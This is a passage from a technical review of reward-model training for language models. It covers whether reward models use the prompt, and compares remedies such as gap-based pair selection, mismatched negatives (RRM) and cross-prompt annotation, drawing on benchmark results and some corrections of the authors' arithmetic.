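The Bradley-Terry loss increases the total reward gap but doesn't control whether the prompt-free or the prompt-related part grows. If the prompt-free gap is negative, growth in either part helps, because the model either learns more about the prompt or becomes less biased against the preferred response. If the prompt-free gap is already large, an update helps less. When the prompt-related gap is also large, the model ranks the pair confidently and the gradient is close to zero. When the prompt-related gap is small, the model ranks the pair correctly using features that have little to do with the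 prompt, and further training could make it rely on them more.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry weight is 0.12 for any pair with a total gap of 2, whether the gap comes entirely from the responses or entirely from their fit with the prompt. Mao and colleagues' method would tend to skip a pair whose gap comes from the responses and train on one whose gap comes from fit with the prompt. At each step, it divides the sampled prompt-free gaps into a low and a high cluster and uses the boundary to update a running threshold. Pairs above the threshold go back into the dataset, where they can be sampled again a limited number of times.

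Two experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model tested the method on altered versions of SHP, a preference dataset built from Reddit posts. In the length-biased version, the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, the prompt-free gap rose quickly on those pairs and fell on the rest, as it would if the model were learning to reward length. For most pairs, the new method kept the prompt-free gap near zero while the prompt-related gap grew.

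The other version contained contradictory prompts. For half of the SHP pairs, Mao and colleagues added a copy with the label reversed and a new instruction at the end of the prompt. If the originally preferred response was longer, the instruction was to write the shortest possible response. Otherwise, it was to write the longest possible one. A model that didn't use the prompt couldn't fit both examples, because they had the same two responses with opposite labels.

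The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench for these experiments and for larger models trained on unaltered data.

| Training data | Reward model | Ordinary training | Favouring small prompt-free gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, length-biased | Llama, 1B | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| SHP, contradictory prompts added | Llama, 1B | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| SHP, unaltered | Llama, 8B | 63% | 72% |
| SHP, unaltered | Mistral, 7B | 55% | 64% |
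| 300,000 pairs from a standard mixture | Llama, 8B | 72% | 82% |
| 300,000 pairs from a standard mixture | Mistral, 7B | 66% | 75% |

Each figure is the mean of three runs, and the improvements are well above the variation between runs. The 1B model scored 52.0% when trained on only the original SHP pairs, so the method reversed almost all of the drop caused by the contradictory pairs. On the standard mixture, the 8B model also scored above the 77% that Mao and colleagues got with Liu and colleagues' remedy, which adds responses from other prompts to the training data.

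Better reward models also led to better answers. Mao and colleagues used 8B reward models trained on SHP to pick the best of 32 responses. The better reward model raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison with a reference model's answers, from 35.8% to 44.7%. When the reward models labelled pairs for DPO instead, the win rate rose from 30.5% to 40.6%.

The accuracy gains are large, but they are less convincing as evidence that the models learned to use the prompt. Random guessing scores 50% on RewardBench, and the 1B models were close to that overall. In the harder chat category, the length-biased model improved only from 29.8% to 31.1%, so it still chose the wrong response more than two-thirds of the time.

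Mao and colleagues report that, on the contradictory data, their method favoured the original pairs, which were harder to learn than the reversed copies. Part of the recovery may therefore come from training less on the misleading examples. The RewardBench average doesn't show whether the model learned to prefer a short response when the prompt asked for one.

The larger experiments also lack a useful control. Mao and colleagues mention that one could train more on pairs with a small total gap, which the model hasn't yet learned, but they compare their method only with ordinary training and Liu and colleagues' remedy. With $p$ close to 1, the prompt-free gap nearly equals the total gap, so the two selection rules would pick mostly the same pairs. Some of the improvement could therefore come from skipping easy examples, regardless of why they are easy.

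Mao and colleagues say their main limitation is the assumption that a reward is the sum of a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part. A real reward model might instead multiply relevance by length, for example, and the estimated parts would then be wrong, so they don't use the prompt-related reward directly as a score. When they simulated such a multiplicative reward, the estimated prompt-free gap was still lower for most pairs with a shorter preferred response. The estimate may therefore be good enough to choose training pairs even when its exact value is unreliable.

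### Scores fall sharply under a wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each HelpSteer2 response under its own prompt and under four prompts drawn at random from other conversations. For the six widely used reward models in their main analysis, the wrong prompts lowered scores by an average of 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations, based on the spread of each model's scores under the correct prompts. For five of the six, the average drop was more than 3 standard deviations, enough to take an average response to around the bottom of the original range. Between 88% and 99% of responses scored higher under their own prompt than under all four wrong ones, compared with 20% by chance. These results seem to conflict with Mao and colleagues' replacement test, which might suggest that the prompt has little effect on reward model scores.

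The models could also detect less obvious mismatches. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model write related prompts that asked for something else, and scores still fell by 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations when these replaced the original prompts.

The drop under random prompts comes from the mismatch between prompt and response, not from a higher prompt offset for the original prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this by replacing every response with the same polite, empty reply. The original prompt then scored higher than all four random prompts only 19% to 21% of the time, in line with the 20% expected by chance.

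The large drops are partly due to the exact input format these models expect. Removing the end-of-text marker shrank the drop by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main models that use one, and by 0.57 in the fifth.

Same-prompt training data contains no responses deliberately paired with the wrong prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss on such data doesn't determine how a model should score them. The developers of released models might have added some, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own models. Their 1.7-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry models, trained only on HelpSteer2's same-prompt pairs, scored responses about 2.0 standard deviations lower under wrong prompts. Models of the same size trained on ratings scored them about 2.8 standard deviations lower. Much of the Bradley-Terry models' sensitivity to the prompt probably comes from the language model they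 started from, which had already learned what text tends to follow a given prompt.

### Why the two results can both be true

The two tests measure different quantities. Let $\delta_w$ be the amount by which the preferred response's score falls when we change the prompt from $x$ to $x'$, and let $\delta_l$ be the same for the rejected response. The new reward gap is

$$d(x') = d(x) - (\delta_w - \delta_l).$$

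Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measure the average fall in individual scores. Mao and colleagues measure the gap, which changes only if one score falls further than the other. Suppose a model gives the two goldfish poems these scores:

| | Under the goldfish prompt | Under the kettle prompt | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better poem | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Weaker poem | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Reward gap | 1 | 1 | |

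Both scores drop sharply because neither poem helps with limescale, but the gap between them stays the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that tests based on reward gaps cancel any shift the two responses share.

A simple reward model would produce both results if it used the prompt only to score a response's relevance, then added a score for general qualities such as fluency, detail and layout. Two responses to the same prompt are usually both relevant, so their relevance scores cancel and the general qualities determine which response scores higher. The model would do well on ordinary same-prompt pairs if those qualities usually predict the label.

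It is uncertain whether actual reward models work like this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not score QRM-Llama3-8B, so the arithmetic shows that the findings are compatible but not that one model has both properties. Testing with a random prompt can't resolve this either, because it makes both responses irrelevant. A better test would keep both responses relevant and change the prompt so that the previously rejected response becomes the right choice.

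### Tests in which the prompt decides the winner

Shen, Chen and colleagues proposed an early test of whether reward models use the prompt in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (2023). Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, pairs two similarly worded instructions that need different answers. A good reward model should score each answer higher with its own instruction than with the other one. Ordinary reward models did much worse than people did.

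Zhou and Li (2026) built a larger, more recent test in *RMGAP*. They selected 3,371 candidate tasks from existing collections of chat, writing, reasoning and safety prompts, and built 1,097 test items from them. For each item, language models wrote four responses in styles that varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each, so that only that response suited the prompt. In one example, the task is to define armed robbery. A terse, highly formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one goes with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community workshop.

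Each of the four responses is the right answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to the other three. A model that ignores the prompt ranks the responses in the same order every time. For any two responses, it ranks the pair correctly under one's prompt and incorrectly under the other's, so its pairwise accuracy is exactly 50%, barring ties. It always picks the same response as the best of four, so it is right 25% of the time. Favouring long, polished or well-formatted answers can't raise either figure.

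| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt (calculated) | 50% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% |

The best reward models clearly use the prompt for more than recognising relevance. The Skywork model's pairwise result also limits how often it does so. When two responses each suit a different prompt, they can be compared under both prompts. The model gets both comparisons right only if changing the prompt reverses its preference in the correct direction. With an average accuracy of 70%, this must happen for between 40% and 70% of such pairs. For the rest, the model either prefers the same response under both prompts or reverses its preference in the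 wrong direction.

The DPO model's implicit reward was about as accurate as a model that ignores the prompt. The Tulu reward model built on the same underlying network was seven points more accurate.

A perfect score may not be attainable, because language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the checking, although Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the tasks by hand. The benchmark covers differences in style, so it doesn't measure how well reward models detect responses that break a factual or logical condition in the prompt.

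Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing what it asked for. The Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings only 58% of the time, so it also responds to changes in the prompt that should make no difference. But a model that ignored the prompt would score 100%, so high consistency alone isn't reassuring. The two DPO models were about as consistent, at 56% and 59%, but far less accurate.

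Three of these models also appear in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test. The Tulu reward model's scores fell by 1.09 standard deviations under a wrong prompt, about a third as much as those of URM (3.25) and the Skywork model (3.16). Yet it was only five to seven points less accurate than the other two on RMGAP. URM's scores fell slightly more than the Skywork model's, but URM was less accurate on RMGAP. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that a bigger penalty for irrelevant responses brings an equally large improvement in choosing between relevant ones.

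## Does it help to add rejected responses taken from other prompts?

In same-prompt pairs, a response is seldom preferred under one prompt and rejected under another, so a reward model can do well on them while ignoring the prompt. Developers can create such cases without annotators by taking a response written for one prompt, placing it under a different prompt and labeling it as rejected.

### Sparrow's distractors

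DeepMind used mismatched negatives to train Sparrow, a dialogue agent that could search the web for evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of two to five possible next statements. The developers split each comparison into pairs of the best statement and one of the others. To help the reward model penalise off-topic answers, they added to each pair a "distractor", a response drawn at random from the rest of the preference data. The statements in each comparison all continued the same conversation, so probably few of them were off-topic.

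The loss treats the three responses as a contest with one winner. If $r_b$, $r_o$ and $r_d$ are the scores of the best response, the other candidate and the distractor, it is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_b}+e^{r_o}+e^{r_d}}.$$

Each losing response gets a downward push equal to the model's probability that it wins. When all three scores are equal, that probability is one third for each loser. When the scores are 2, 1 and −2, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the push on the distractor is a twentieth of the push on the other candidate. The example then behaves almost like an ordinary same-prompt pair.

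Sparrow also had web search, 23 rules of conduct and reinforcement learning, so its overall performance can't tell us how much the distractors contributed.

### Fourteen extra pairs from each original

Liu and colleagues, who argued that preference data can't always separate quality from shortcuts, proposed a larger version of the idea. They call the result a robust reward model (RRM).

They started with 700,000 preference pairs from a mixture of public datasets and shuffled them twice to give each example two random partners. Together, the three examples contain six responses, which can form 15 pairs under the first example's prompt. One is the original pair, and the other 14 are new. If the first example has the goldfish prompt, the labels are as follows.

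| Responses compared under the goldfish prompt | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The two goldfish poems | 1 | The annotator's original choice |
| A goldfish poem and a borrowed response | 8 | The poem wins |
| Two borrowed responses | 6 | Tie |

In four of the eight mismatched negatives, the weaker poem is the preferred response, so a response rejected in the original data can be preferred in an added pair.

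Most of these additions would be too easy to teach much, so Liu and colleagues filtered them. They first trained an ordinary reward model on the 700,000 original pairs, starting from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter language model. This reward model reads the prompt and both responses together and estimates the probability that the first response is better. They ran it on a random half of the additions and kept those where its estimate differed from the label by at least 0.2, with ties labeled 0.5. This means they kept a mismatched negative if the model gave the on-topic response at most an 80% chance of winning, and a tie if it gave either response at least a 70% chance.

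Liu and colleagues used the same recipe to train a new model on the original pairs and the surviving additions, 2.4 million examples in total. By these figures, about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million additions they tested survived, or 35%.

A model that scores one response at a time needs a way to train on ties. One option is to set the target probability to one half, so that any gap between the two scores adds to the loss. Glaese and colleagues did this when raters declared a tie. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses RRM as its main comparison on a dataset of 70,000 pairs, and reports that fitting RRM's ties into Bradley-Terry training took "a non-trivial modification". *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also makes tie pairs, by pairing two answers with an irrelevant query.

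### How the added pairs dilute a shortcut

Before filtering, every response is preferred in four of the mismatched pairs and rejected in four. It is preferred under its own prompt over four responses borrowed from other prompts. Each shuffle also assigns it to exactly one other prompt, where it is rejected in favor of both responses written for that prompt. A reward model that ignores the prompt therefore can't get a lower loss on these pairs than it would by giving every response the same score. With equal scores, the gradients from each response's four wins and four losses cancel, and because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the scores, the loss is then at its minimum for such a model.

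Length shows how this works for a particular shortcut. In about 60% of the original pairs, the preferred response was longer. In the unfiltered mismatched pairs the share is about 50%, because the winners and the losers come from the same pool of responses. One original pair and its eight mismatched negatives together have a longer winner about 51% of the time:

$$\frac{0.6 + 8 \times 0.5}{9} \approx 0.51.$$

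A reward model whose only input was which response is longer would minimise its loss on the original pairs by scoring the longer response 0.41 higher. On the enlarged set, the best gap would be 0.04.

This balance depends on the pairs in which the weaker poem wins. Sparrow's loss rewards only the best response, so if raters tend to pick longer responses, the winners will still be longer on average than the distractors.

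Filtering probably pushes the data further in the same direction. A first model that favours length will misjudge mismatched pairs in which the off-topic response is longer, and the filter keeps those pairs. Liu and colleagues found that preferred responses in the final training data were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

The same dilution should work for shortcuts that nobody has identified. To test this, Liu and colleagues planted one. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred responses and trained an ordinary model and an RRM on the altered data. In an original pair where only one response has the planted phrase, that response always wins. After adding all eight mismatched negatives per example, it would win only about 56% of the time. (This is a calculation from the design, before filtering, and it ignores responses that already began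 that way.)

They then sampled responses from Gemma, added the phrase to a random 5% to 50% of them, and used each reward model to select the best of 8 or 64. The ordinary model selected responses with the phrase more often than the RRM did. A second test, with bold type and an emoji added to the preferred responses, gave the same result for the emoji.

Liu and colleagues go further and claim that training on the original and added pairs removes any effect of such artifacts on the preference label, but the labels don't guarantee this. A model could prefer on-topic responses to off-topic ones, treat two off-topic responses as tied, and prefer the longer of two on-topic responses. It would agree with the label on every added pair and still get 60% of the original pairs right by choosing the longer response. The added pairs can't rule out this model because none of them compares two on-topic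 responses.

A network may well not learn such a conditional rule. If it gives a fixed bonus for length regardless of topic, training on the ties and on the mismatched pairs that the first model got wrong penalizes that bonus. Experiments are needed to determine whether training removes the shortcut or confines it to on-topic responses.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

Liu and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with RRMs at two sizes. Mao and colleagues later re-ran the RRM method as a baseline for their own method, using 300,000 pairs from the same mixture and two other language models. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the ordinary model first and the RRM second.

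| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B (Liu and colleagues) | 97.8 → 96.5 | 51.5 → 65.6 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 | 80.6 → 84.2 |
| Gemma 2B (Liu and colleagues) | 96.5 → 97.2 | 42.5 → 49.0 | 72.7 → 72.7 | 72.3 → 70.1 | 71.0 → 72.3 |
| Llama 8B (Mao and colleagues) | 93 → 95 | 50 → 56 | 67 → 75 | 78 → 82 | 72 → 77 |
| Mistral 7B (Mao and colleagues) | 90 → 94 | 49 → 52 | 60 → 65 | 69 → 70 | 66 → 70 |

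The average rises in all four rows. Mao and colleagues report means of three runs, and the gains are larger than the variation between runs. Their replication is more convincing because they were proposing a rival method and so had a reason to look for RRM's weaknesses. On the smaller SHP dataset, RRM raised the average from 63% to 67% for the Llama model and from 55% to 58% for the Mistral model.

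Chat Hard scores improved in every row, and by 14 points for the 9B Gemma model. This category is unusually favourable to the method because in many items the rejected response answers a similar but different instruction, which makes it close to a mismatched negative. Part of the gain may therefore reflect training on the kind of error the test contains. Even so, three of the four RRMs scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

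Results on reasoning are less consistent. Accuracy fell by 4 points for the larger Gemma model and by 2 for the smaller one. Liu and colleagues suggest that length and formatting matter less in mathematics and code, so there was less for the method to correct. The method may also have made reasoning worse. Ranking two solutions to the same problem often depends on spotting one wrong step, which mismatched negatives don't teach, and the original pairs made up only 29% of the RRM's training data. But reasoning accuracy rose in Mao and colleagues' re-run on the same mixture, so the fall may be specific to Liu and colleagues' models or training set-up.

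### Shorter answers, and somewhat better ones

Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of N responses and to label pairs for DPO, then tested the answers on AlpacaEval 2. For comparison, they included ODIN, a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length.

| Use | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
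| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| DPO | RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |

With DPO, the RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2. Most of the 19-point gain therefore reflects answers that were almost 30% shorter and won about as often as before. That is an improvement, since AI judges tend to favour long answers, but a narrower one than the 19 points suggest. The strongest evidence for a wider benefit comes from best of 64, where the raw win rate rose by more than 5 points while the answers became much shorter.

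Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their re-run with reward models trained on SHP. For DPO, RRM raised the length-controlled rate from 30.5% to 39.5% and the raw rate from 38.8% to 40.9%. When used to choose the best of four responses, RRM raised the length-controlled rate by 2 points but lowered the raw rate from 42.5% to 38.4%.

On MT-Bench, where an AI judge marks two-turn conversations out of 10, the RRM raised the score of Liu and colleagues' DPO model from 7.27 to 8.31. ODIN, which is designed to address only length, scored 8.39. Removing the preference for length may therefore account for much of RRM's benefit on these tests, though the test with the planted phrase shows that the method can weaken other shortcuts too.

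Leaving out the ties made little difference. The length-controlled win rate fell by 0.8 points, while the MT-Bench score rose to 8.44 because second-turn scores improved. Liu and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, and one score fell while the other rose, so there is no clear evidence that ties help. This is a little surprising, because the ties penalise a fixed bonus for length most directly. The mismatched pairs left after filtering may already penalise such a bonus, since in many of them the first model presumably gave length or formatting more weight than relevance.

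### More data, harder data or mismatched data?

The RRM differed from the ordinary model in more than the source of its rejected responses. It trained on 2.4 million examples instead of 700,000. Both models went through their data once in batches of 128, so the RRM had about 18,750 updates and the ordinary model about 5,500. The added examples were also filtered to keep those the first model had misjudged, while the original pairs were not.

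More passes through the original data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because Liu and colleagues found that one pass was best for reward model training. But they didn't compare the RRM with a model trained on 1.7 million further same-prompt pairs, or on the same number of examples selected for difficulty, so we can't say how much of the gain came from the mismatch itself.

Ties made up six of every 14 additions, and perhaps a larger share of those that survived, because a reward model can usually tell an on-topic response from an off-topic one. Liu and colleagues give only the total, not how many were ties. If most of the surviving additions were ties, the version without ties had far less extra data and still produced equally good language models, which would suggest that the amount of data wasn't decisive.

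Mao and colleagues come closest to offering a rival explanation. Their method, which selects among the original same-prompt pairs, improved the Llama model by 10 points, twice as much as RRM did. They argue that RRM does worse because training on artificial combinations disturbs the preferences the model learns from people.

That explanation is plausible, because Xie and colleagues found that pairs with very different representations produce larger updates, and a poem is very different from a set of kettle instructions. But Mao and colleagues didn't test it directly. Their comparison changes both the data and the selection rule, so it shows that a developer can beat RRM without training on mismatched negatives, but not that those negatives were harmful.

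All of these experiments kept the original same-prompt pairs, so they support using mismatched negatives as a supplement but not as a replacement. A model trained on mismatched negatives alone would get no labels about which of two relevant answers is better, and best-of-N depends on that judgement. There seems to be no published comparison that holds the number of training pairs fixed and varies the share that are mismatched.

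Mismatched negatives and RRM's ties don't make scores comparable across prompts either, because both responses in an added pair appear under the same prompt.

### Are random negatives too easy?

Search engine developers face a closely related problem. They train a retrieval model to score how well a passage answers a query, and they need irrelevant passages to do it. According to *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey of the field, randomly drawn passages are mostly easy to tell apart from relevant ones and give a weak learning signal. A common alternative that takes little extra computation is to reuse the correct passages for other queries in the same training batch, but these often become too easy as training goes on. Some developers still use them at the start, when a model isn't yet ready to benefit from harder ones.

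Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, raise the same objection for models that score individual steps of a solution. They avoid using random steps from other problems as negatives because these are unrelated to the context and so often too easy to reject. They instead use a later step from the same solution as a wrong continuation at an earlier point. For example, the final root of a quadratic equation may be correct, but it doesn't follow from a half-finished simplification. The later step is on topic, so a model can't reject it by recognising the subject. This technique increased their training set from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000 without new labels. They give the objection to random negatives as a reason for their design, but don't support it with a comparison there.

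*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment that used repeated rounds of DPO to train a language model for mathematics, rather than a reward model. The preferred response was always a correct answer, and harder rejected responses led to a better final model.

The objection is mostly right about unfiltered random negatives. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's wrong-prompt test, even reward models trained only on same-prompt pairs scored responses much lower under the wrong prompt. Most random negatives would therefore take up computing time and change the model very little.

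RRM addresses the objection by filtering out added pairs that a first reward model already judges well. The filter discarded about 65% of the additions tested, which confirms that many were easy, but the remaining additions still outnumbered the original examples. Filtering takes more computation, because a developer has to train one reward model, run it on millions of pairs and then train a second. The surviving pairs are useful because the first model judged them badly, which reveals its particular weaknesses, whereas a poem paired with a random response about a kettle would be too easy to do so.

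Difficulty also depends on how similar the two prompts are. Ordinary reward models did poorly on Contrast Instructions, where the paired prompts are similarly worded. Borrowing a response from a similar prompt could therefore provide a harder negative than borrowing one at random, but the response is also more likely to be a good answer to the new prompt. The retrieval survey calls this a false negative and notes that the problem is much worse when developers deliberately search for hard examples.

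### When the borrowed response is better

Random borrowing also produces false negatives. "Could you tell me more about what you need?" may be a reasonable reply to hundreds of prompts, but RRM would label it worse than any response written for the given prompt.

That label rests on the assumption that a response generated for a prompt is at least acceptable, even if annotators rejected it in the original pair. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail when safety is at stake. Suppose a user asks how to make a weapon, and annotators preferred a refusal to a response that complied. Four of the added pairs then label the compliant response as better than a response borrowed from another prompt. If the borrowed response is about kettles, the label is at best debatable, because irrelevant text does no damage. If it is a refusal written for another dangerous request, the label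 is wrong. Ties have a similar problem, since RRM labels two borrowed responses as equal even when one is harmless and the other is unsafe.

The filter makes this worse because it keeps pairs on which the first model disagrees with the label. A good first model would prefer the borrowed refusal, so the pair would count as a difficult example and stay in the dataset. The filter therefore collects labelling mistakes along with the model's own mistakes. Bradley-Terry training also gives the most weight to labels that contradict a confident model.

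Despite these errors, Safety accuracy rose by 5 points in Liu and colleagues' larger experiment. Pairs with these errors may have been rare, as PKU-SafeRLHF, the one source named for safety, supplied fewer than 27,000 pairs. A developer with more safety data could face a larger problem. Liu and colleagues suggest using a separate safety model to remove added pairs with an unsafe winner, or asking an AI model to check the new labels against written rules.

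A simpler remedy would be to drop the four pairs in which an originally rejected response wins, but that would undo the balance that weakens shortcuts. Among the remaining mismatched pairs, each preferred response would win four times and lose twice, while each rejected response would lose twice and never win. Any feature more common in preferred responses, such as greater length, would again help predict the label.

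## Is it better to compare answers to different prompts?

Developers can also ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts, such as a goldfish poem and a set of kettle instructions, judging each response on its own prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that these comparisons give better data than same-prompt pairs. They reason that annotators make fewer mistakes when one response is much better than the other, and that answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than two answers to the same prompt.

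### Wider gaps, fewer wrong labels

The argument assumes that every response has a true value $r$, and that an annotator picks the better of two responses with probability $\xi(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their true values. As $\Delta$ grows, $\xi$ rises from 0.5, which is chance, towards 1. Sun and colleagues mostly use $\xi(\Delta) = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\beta$ here stands for the annotator's skill. With $\beta = 1$, the annotator is right 62% of the time when the values differ by 0.5 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2.

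Their Proposition 10 is about the differences themselves. It assumes that the true values of a language model's responses to a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution, whose mean and variance can change from prompt to prompt. Two responses to the same prompt $x$ then differ, on average, by no more than responses to two randomly chosen prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\big|r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big|.$$

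Responses to one prompt vary around the same average. Responses to different prompts vary around different averages, which usually pushes them further apart.

Theorem 11 makes the same claim about the share of correct labels:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\xi\big(|r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)|\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\xi\big(|r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)|\big).$$

The theorem also covers distributions other than the Gaussian, provided they are symmetric, have a single peak and keep the same shape from prompt to prompt. It requires $\xi$ to rise ever more slowly as the difference grows, which $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ does. The published proof assumes that the difference between two draws has the same shape as a single draw. This is true of Gaussian distributions but not of symmetric ones in general, so the proof is incomplete for the wider class. The result holds without that assumption if all prompts have the same spread.

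Comparing responses across prompts improves label accuracy more when the prompts differ more. Let $s^2$ be the variance of true values within a prompt and $t^2$ the variance of the prompts' averages. The difference between two responses has variance $2s^2$ within a prompt and $2s^2 + 2t^2$ across prompts, so if $t = s$, crossing prompts has the same effect as doubling $s^2$. Sun and colleagues calculate that 67.5% of labels are correct when $\beta^2 s^2$ is 1 and 72.5% when it is 2. Cross-prompt comparison would therefore produce the same increase if $t = s$ and $\beta^2 s^2 = 1$.

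These percentages are slightly wrong. They fit the published formula only if $s^2$ is the variance of the difference between two responses. Sun and colleagues define $s^2$ as the variance of a single response, so the shares should be 72.5% and 77.8%. The improvement is about five points with either definition.

Comparing answers to different prompts brings no improvement if answer quality has the same average and spread for every prompt. Human ratings hardly varied between prompts in HelpSteer2, and in HelpSteer they varied at most about as much between prompts as within them. An equal split between these two kinds of variation is therefore near the favourable end of the range found in real data.

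### Forty thousand simulated labels

Sun and colleagues tested the idea with simulated annotators. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, called the gold reward model, as the true values and added errors with the formula above. They took prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, each with about 42,000 training prompts. They generated the responses with six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each.

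The simulated annotator compared two random responses to one prompt in the same-prompt design and two random prompt-response pairs in the cross-prompt design. Both designs used 40,000 labels and an annotator skill of $\beta = 1$.

The reward models were much smaller than usual. Gemma 2B converted each prompt and response into a fixed numerical representation, and only the small model that took this representation as input was trained on the labels. One version was a three-layer network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two, a network and a set of decision trees, were classifiers trained to predict whether a response had won its comparison, without being given the competing response. Sun and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to each of about 2,300 unseen prompts, and measured how much this improved the gold score.

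Cross-prompt labels led to better picks overall, and further runs with prompts from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback gave the same result. Sun and colleagues present these results in charts and don't give the numbers in the text. The result is surprisingly strong because best-of-500 only compares responses to the same prompt.

One reason to expect the classifiers to learn better from comparing answers to different prompts is that the labels better reflect a response's general quality. In a same-prompt pair, an excellent poem that loses to a slightly better one gets the same label as a terrible poem. If the opponent is a random response to a random prompt, the excellent poem will usually win.

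In two further settings, Sun and colleagues varied how different the same-prompt responses were. The gold model scored ten responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired either the two in the middle of the ranking or the best and the worst. With the middle two, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparison helped a great deal. With the best and the worst, cross-prompt comparison had little advantage, though it didn't clearly do harm. Across all the settings, cross-prompt comparison helped more when same-prompt responses had similar scores.

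This pattern supports the wider-gap explanation. It also suggests that developers could get much of the benefit from same-prompt comparisons by pairing responses with wider gaps between them. They would need some way to score the responses before annotation, as Sun and colleagues did with the gold model.

Sun and colleagues report that random same-prompt pairs had score differences close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, and conclude that ordinary preference data probably lacks variety. This result is hard to reconcile with their assumption that scores are Gaussian, under which the scores of two random responses differ on average by 4.6 times as much as those of the middle two of ten. Either the scores were far from Gaussian or the two kinds of pairs had only loosely similar score differences.

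### A correct label may be about the prompts

The share of correct labels is a poor measure of how much a reward model can learn from them. Suppose we add 100 to the true value of every poem. Annotators would then correctly label every comparison between a poem and instructions for a kettle, but the labels would contain no information about what makes a poem or a set of instructions good.

The Gaussian example shows the same problem in a milder form. When variance between prompts equals variance within them, half of the variance in a cross-prompt difference comes from the prompts. Even an annotator who made no mistakes would choose the response that is better relative to its own prompt's average only 75% of the time. An annotator whose same-prompt labels are 67.5% correct would choose it about 65% of the time. This annotator's cross-prompt labels are 72.5% correct, but they are slightly less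 reliable than same-prompt labels as evidence of how good each response is for its prompt.

A network can partly correct for this because its input includes the prompt. If poems win most of their comparisons with household advice, the network can learn a higher average score for poems and use the remaining variation to learn what makes a good poem. But it has to learn both from the same 40,000 labels, whereas same-prompt labels reflect only differences between the responses.

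Apart from more accurate labels, the most likely reason cross-prompt labels improved best-of-500 is that responses to different prompts differ in more ways. If a language model nearly always refuses one request and nearly always answers another, same-prompt pairs seldom compare a refusal with an answer, but cross-prompt pairs often do. What the reward model learns from those comparisons also helps it choose between 500 responses to one prompt, a few of which may be refusals. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of label accuracy. Separating them would require giving both designs the same error rate.

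The gold reward model also complicates the comparison if it learned from same-prompt pairs, as most reward models do, because that training doesn't determine its prompt offsets. With the earlier scores of 5 for the better kettle instructions and 2 for the better poem, the simulated annotator would choose the instructions 95% of the time. After the shift that lowered the kettle score to 0, it would choose the poem 88% of the time, and each choice would count as correct under the scores that produced it.

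Arbitrary offsets couldn't have directly inflated the final scores, because they don't affect best-of-500. If anything, they gave the cross-prompt models irrelevant differences to learn. But they could have made the cross-prompt labels look more accurate than human labels would be, because wider gaps lead to fewer simulated errors even when the offsets cause those gaps.

Sun and colleagues didn't test filtering across prompts, where cross-prompt labels should have their clearest advantage because they constrain the offsets.

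### Close in quality, different in content

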